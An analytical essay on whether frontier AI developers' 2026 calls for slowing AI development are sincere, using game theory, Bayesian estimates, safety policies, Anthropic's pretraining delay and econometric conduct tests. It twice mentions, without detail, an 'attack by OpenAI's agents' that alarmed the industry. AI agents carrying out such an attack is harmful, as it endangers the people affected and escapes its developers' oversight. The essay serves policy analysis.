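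Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, notes that Hassabis was more cautious than Altman and Musk.

Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. This description fits a stag hunt better, since assurance alone wouldn't stop a company from racing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

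We can't tell which game the companies are in from their public endorsements of pacing, because a company can easily endorse it whatever it intends to do. Suppose a company that means to slow down would endorse pacing 95% of the time, and one that means to keep racing would do so 80% of the time to avoid looking reckless. An observer who thought the two equally likely should raise the probability that an endorsing company means to slow down from 50% to only 54%.

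Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. Anthropic's interest in keeping its lead could explain the call even if Amodei's concern was genuine, as Karpf is willing to grant. It doesn't explain why his rivals agreed so quickly, since a company that is behind wants time to catch up before slowing down. They may have agreed because the attack by OpenAI's agents alarmed all of them, or because agreeing committed them to nothing.

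Expected regulation is a less convincing explanation for the September statements. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the concerns, so the companies had little reason to think his administration would soon make them slow down. They may still have expected rules from Congress or a later administration.

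### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have written down how they might respond to a less careful rival. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, under which the company would also acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

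These clauses give outsiders some evidence, which is rare, of how a company would respond if a rival stopped being careful. They resemble the strategy in the pacing model, where each company holds back until it sees that another has raced. But OpenAI's version is milder, because it requires the company to stay more careful than its rival and so prevents it from matching everything the rival does. The companies may also have included the clauses mainly to keep their options open. How a company behaved after a rival's dangerous release would be much better evidence.

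Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This promise doesn't depend on what rivals do. A company that cared only about its own profits might not keep it if its rivals carried on.

### What companies have done

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

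These steps are better evidence than a statement because they take time and skilled labour. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that calls the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay's direct effect on risk is probably much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The group expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait, which would push back the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if Anthropic keeps it up as AI takes over more of that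 research.

Models in which every company always races don't predict even a small voluntary delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a company that is ahead will slow down alone if it thinks the danger is high enough, which fits Anthropic if Karpf is right that it was leading. Amodei explains Anthropic's strategy differently, as a "race to the top" in which responsible practices attract talented staff and other companies copy those practices to compete for the same people. If he is right, some caution doesn't leave a company worse off overall, and a model that treats all safety work as a sacrifice has the wrong payoffs.

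Several other explanations fit the delay about as well:

- Computing power. A company that is short of chips might have to postpone a training run anyway, and would prefer to give safety as the reason. The staff moves count somewhat against this, because some of the employees had worked on inference, the running of finished models, where a company short of chips would badly need them.
- Public relations. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that its shares rose about 8% to $98.85 on the news, so investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a serious loss. But the price had already climbed from below $83 to about $91.50 since the previous week, so we shouldn't infer much from one morning's trading.
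- Expected regulation. Amodei's essay also proposed a law that would limit the speed of AI development. A company that expects such a law may gain by adapting early and by showing legislators that its version is practical.

These possibilities make the delay weaker evidence of sincerity. Suppose a company sincere about pacing would announce such a delay 30% of the time, and any other company 5% of the time. An observer who started at even odds should become 86% confident that the company was sincere. If a shortage of chips or a wish for good publicity would lead other companies to do the same 20% of the time, the observer should be only 60% confident.

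Outside evaluators may matter more than the delay. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, advocated similar steps across the industry. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, a deadline that outsiders can check. Companies in a stag hunt would welcome this because it helps them trust each other, but so would companies that wanted to avoid a stricter law.

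The law also affects how companies can cooperate. In September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The formal race models leave out this legal risk, which gives companies a reason to make public statements and unilateral commitments instead of negotiating limits with each other, even if they would all prefer a binding agreement. The lack of an agreement therefore doesn't show that the companies don't want one.

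### How economists test firms' conduct

Economists often face the same difficulty, because one pattern of behaviour can fit several theories. Suppose an industry sells 40 units at a price of 6. The firms may be competing fiercely, at a cost of 6 per unit, or acting together as a monopolist would, at a cost of 2 per unit. Outsiders who can't see the costs can't tell which from the price alone.

In 1982, Timothy Bresnahan showed how a change in demand can distinguish the two theories. Suppose buyers would at first buy 10 fewer units for each increase of 1 in the price. A monopolist with a cost of 2 per unit would charge 6, and so would competing firms with a cost of 6. Now a substitute appears that makes buyers twice as sensitive to price, although they would still buy 40 units at 6. Competing firms would keep charging 6, because their cost hasn't changed. A monopolist would cut the price to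 5, because it would now sell 60 units and earn 180 instead of 160. An economist who observes the new price can tell which theory fits better without knowing the cost.

We could treat Anthropic's delay in the same way, by looking for events that would affect it differently under each explanation:

| Event before January | If the company is waiting for safety work | If it is short of chips | If it wants good publicity |
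|---|---|---|---|
| More chips arrive early | It keeps waiting | It starts training | It keeps waiting |
| The safety work finishes early | It starts training | It keeps waiting | It keeps waiting |
| The public loses interest | It keeps waiting | It keeps waiting | It starts training |

All three explanations predict that training will start in January, as announced, if none of these things happens. A company may also have more than one reason to wait.

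A similar test could compare the race models with each other. When outside evaluators start reporting on a company's unreleased systems, its rivals learn more about its progress. That knowledge helps companies hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model but usually makes them cut safety further in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Researchers could measure whether rivals' safety work rises or falls after the reports begin. The reports would need to start at different times for reasons unrelated to the companies' plans, such as a legal deadline that applied to some companies before others. Comparing companies that chose to invite evaluators with those that didn't would be unreliable, because the more careful companies probably invited them first.

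Such a test would need data that companies mostly keep private. Release dates are public, but a model that comes out in June may have been ready in March. Its developer may have spent the three months on safety tests, waited for chips to run it on, or held it back until a rival released something better. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know when each model finished training, how capable it was then, and when the company began using it internally. They would also need to know how much staff time and computing power each company devoted to safety, recorded the same way at every company, since a company can increase its total by relabelling existing work. Records of what managers knew about their rivals at the time would help too.

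No published study appears to have run a test like this on AI developers. Such a test would be hard even with perfect records, because there are few frontier companies, each trains only a handful of major models a year, and events such as the attack by OpenAI's agents affect all of them at once.
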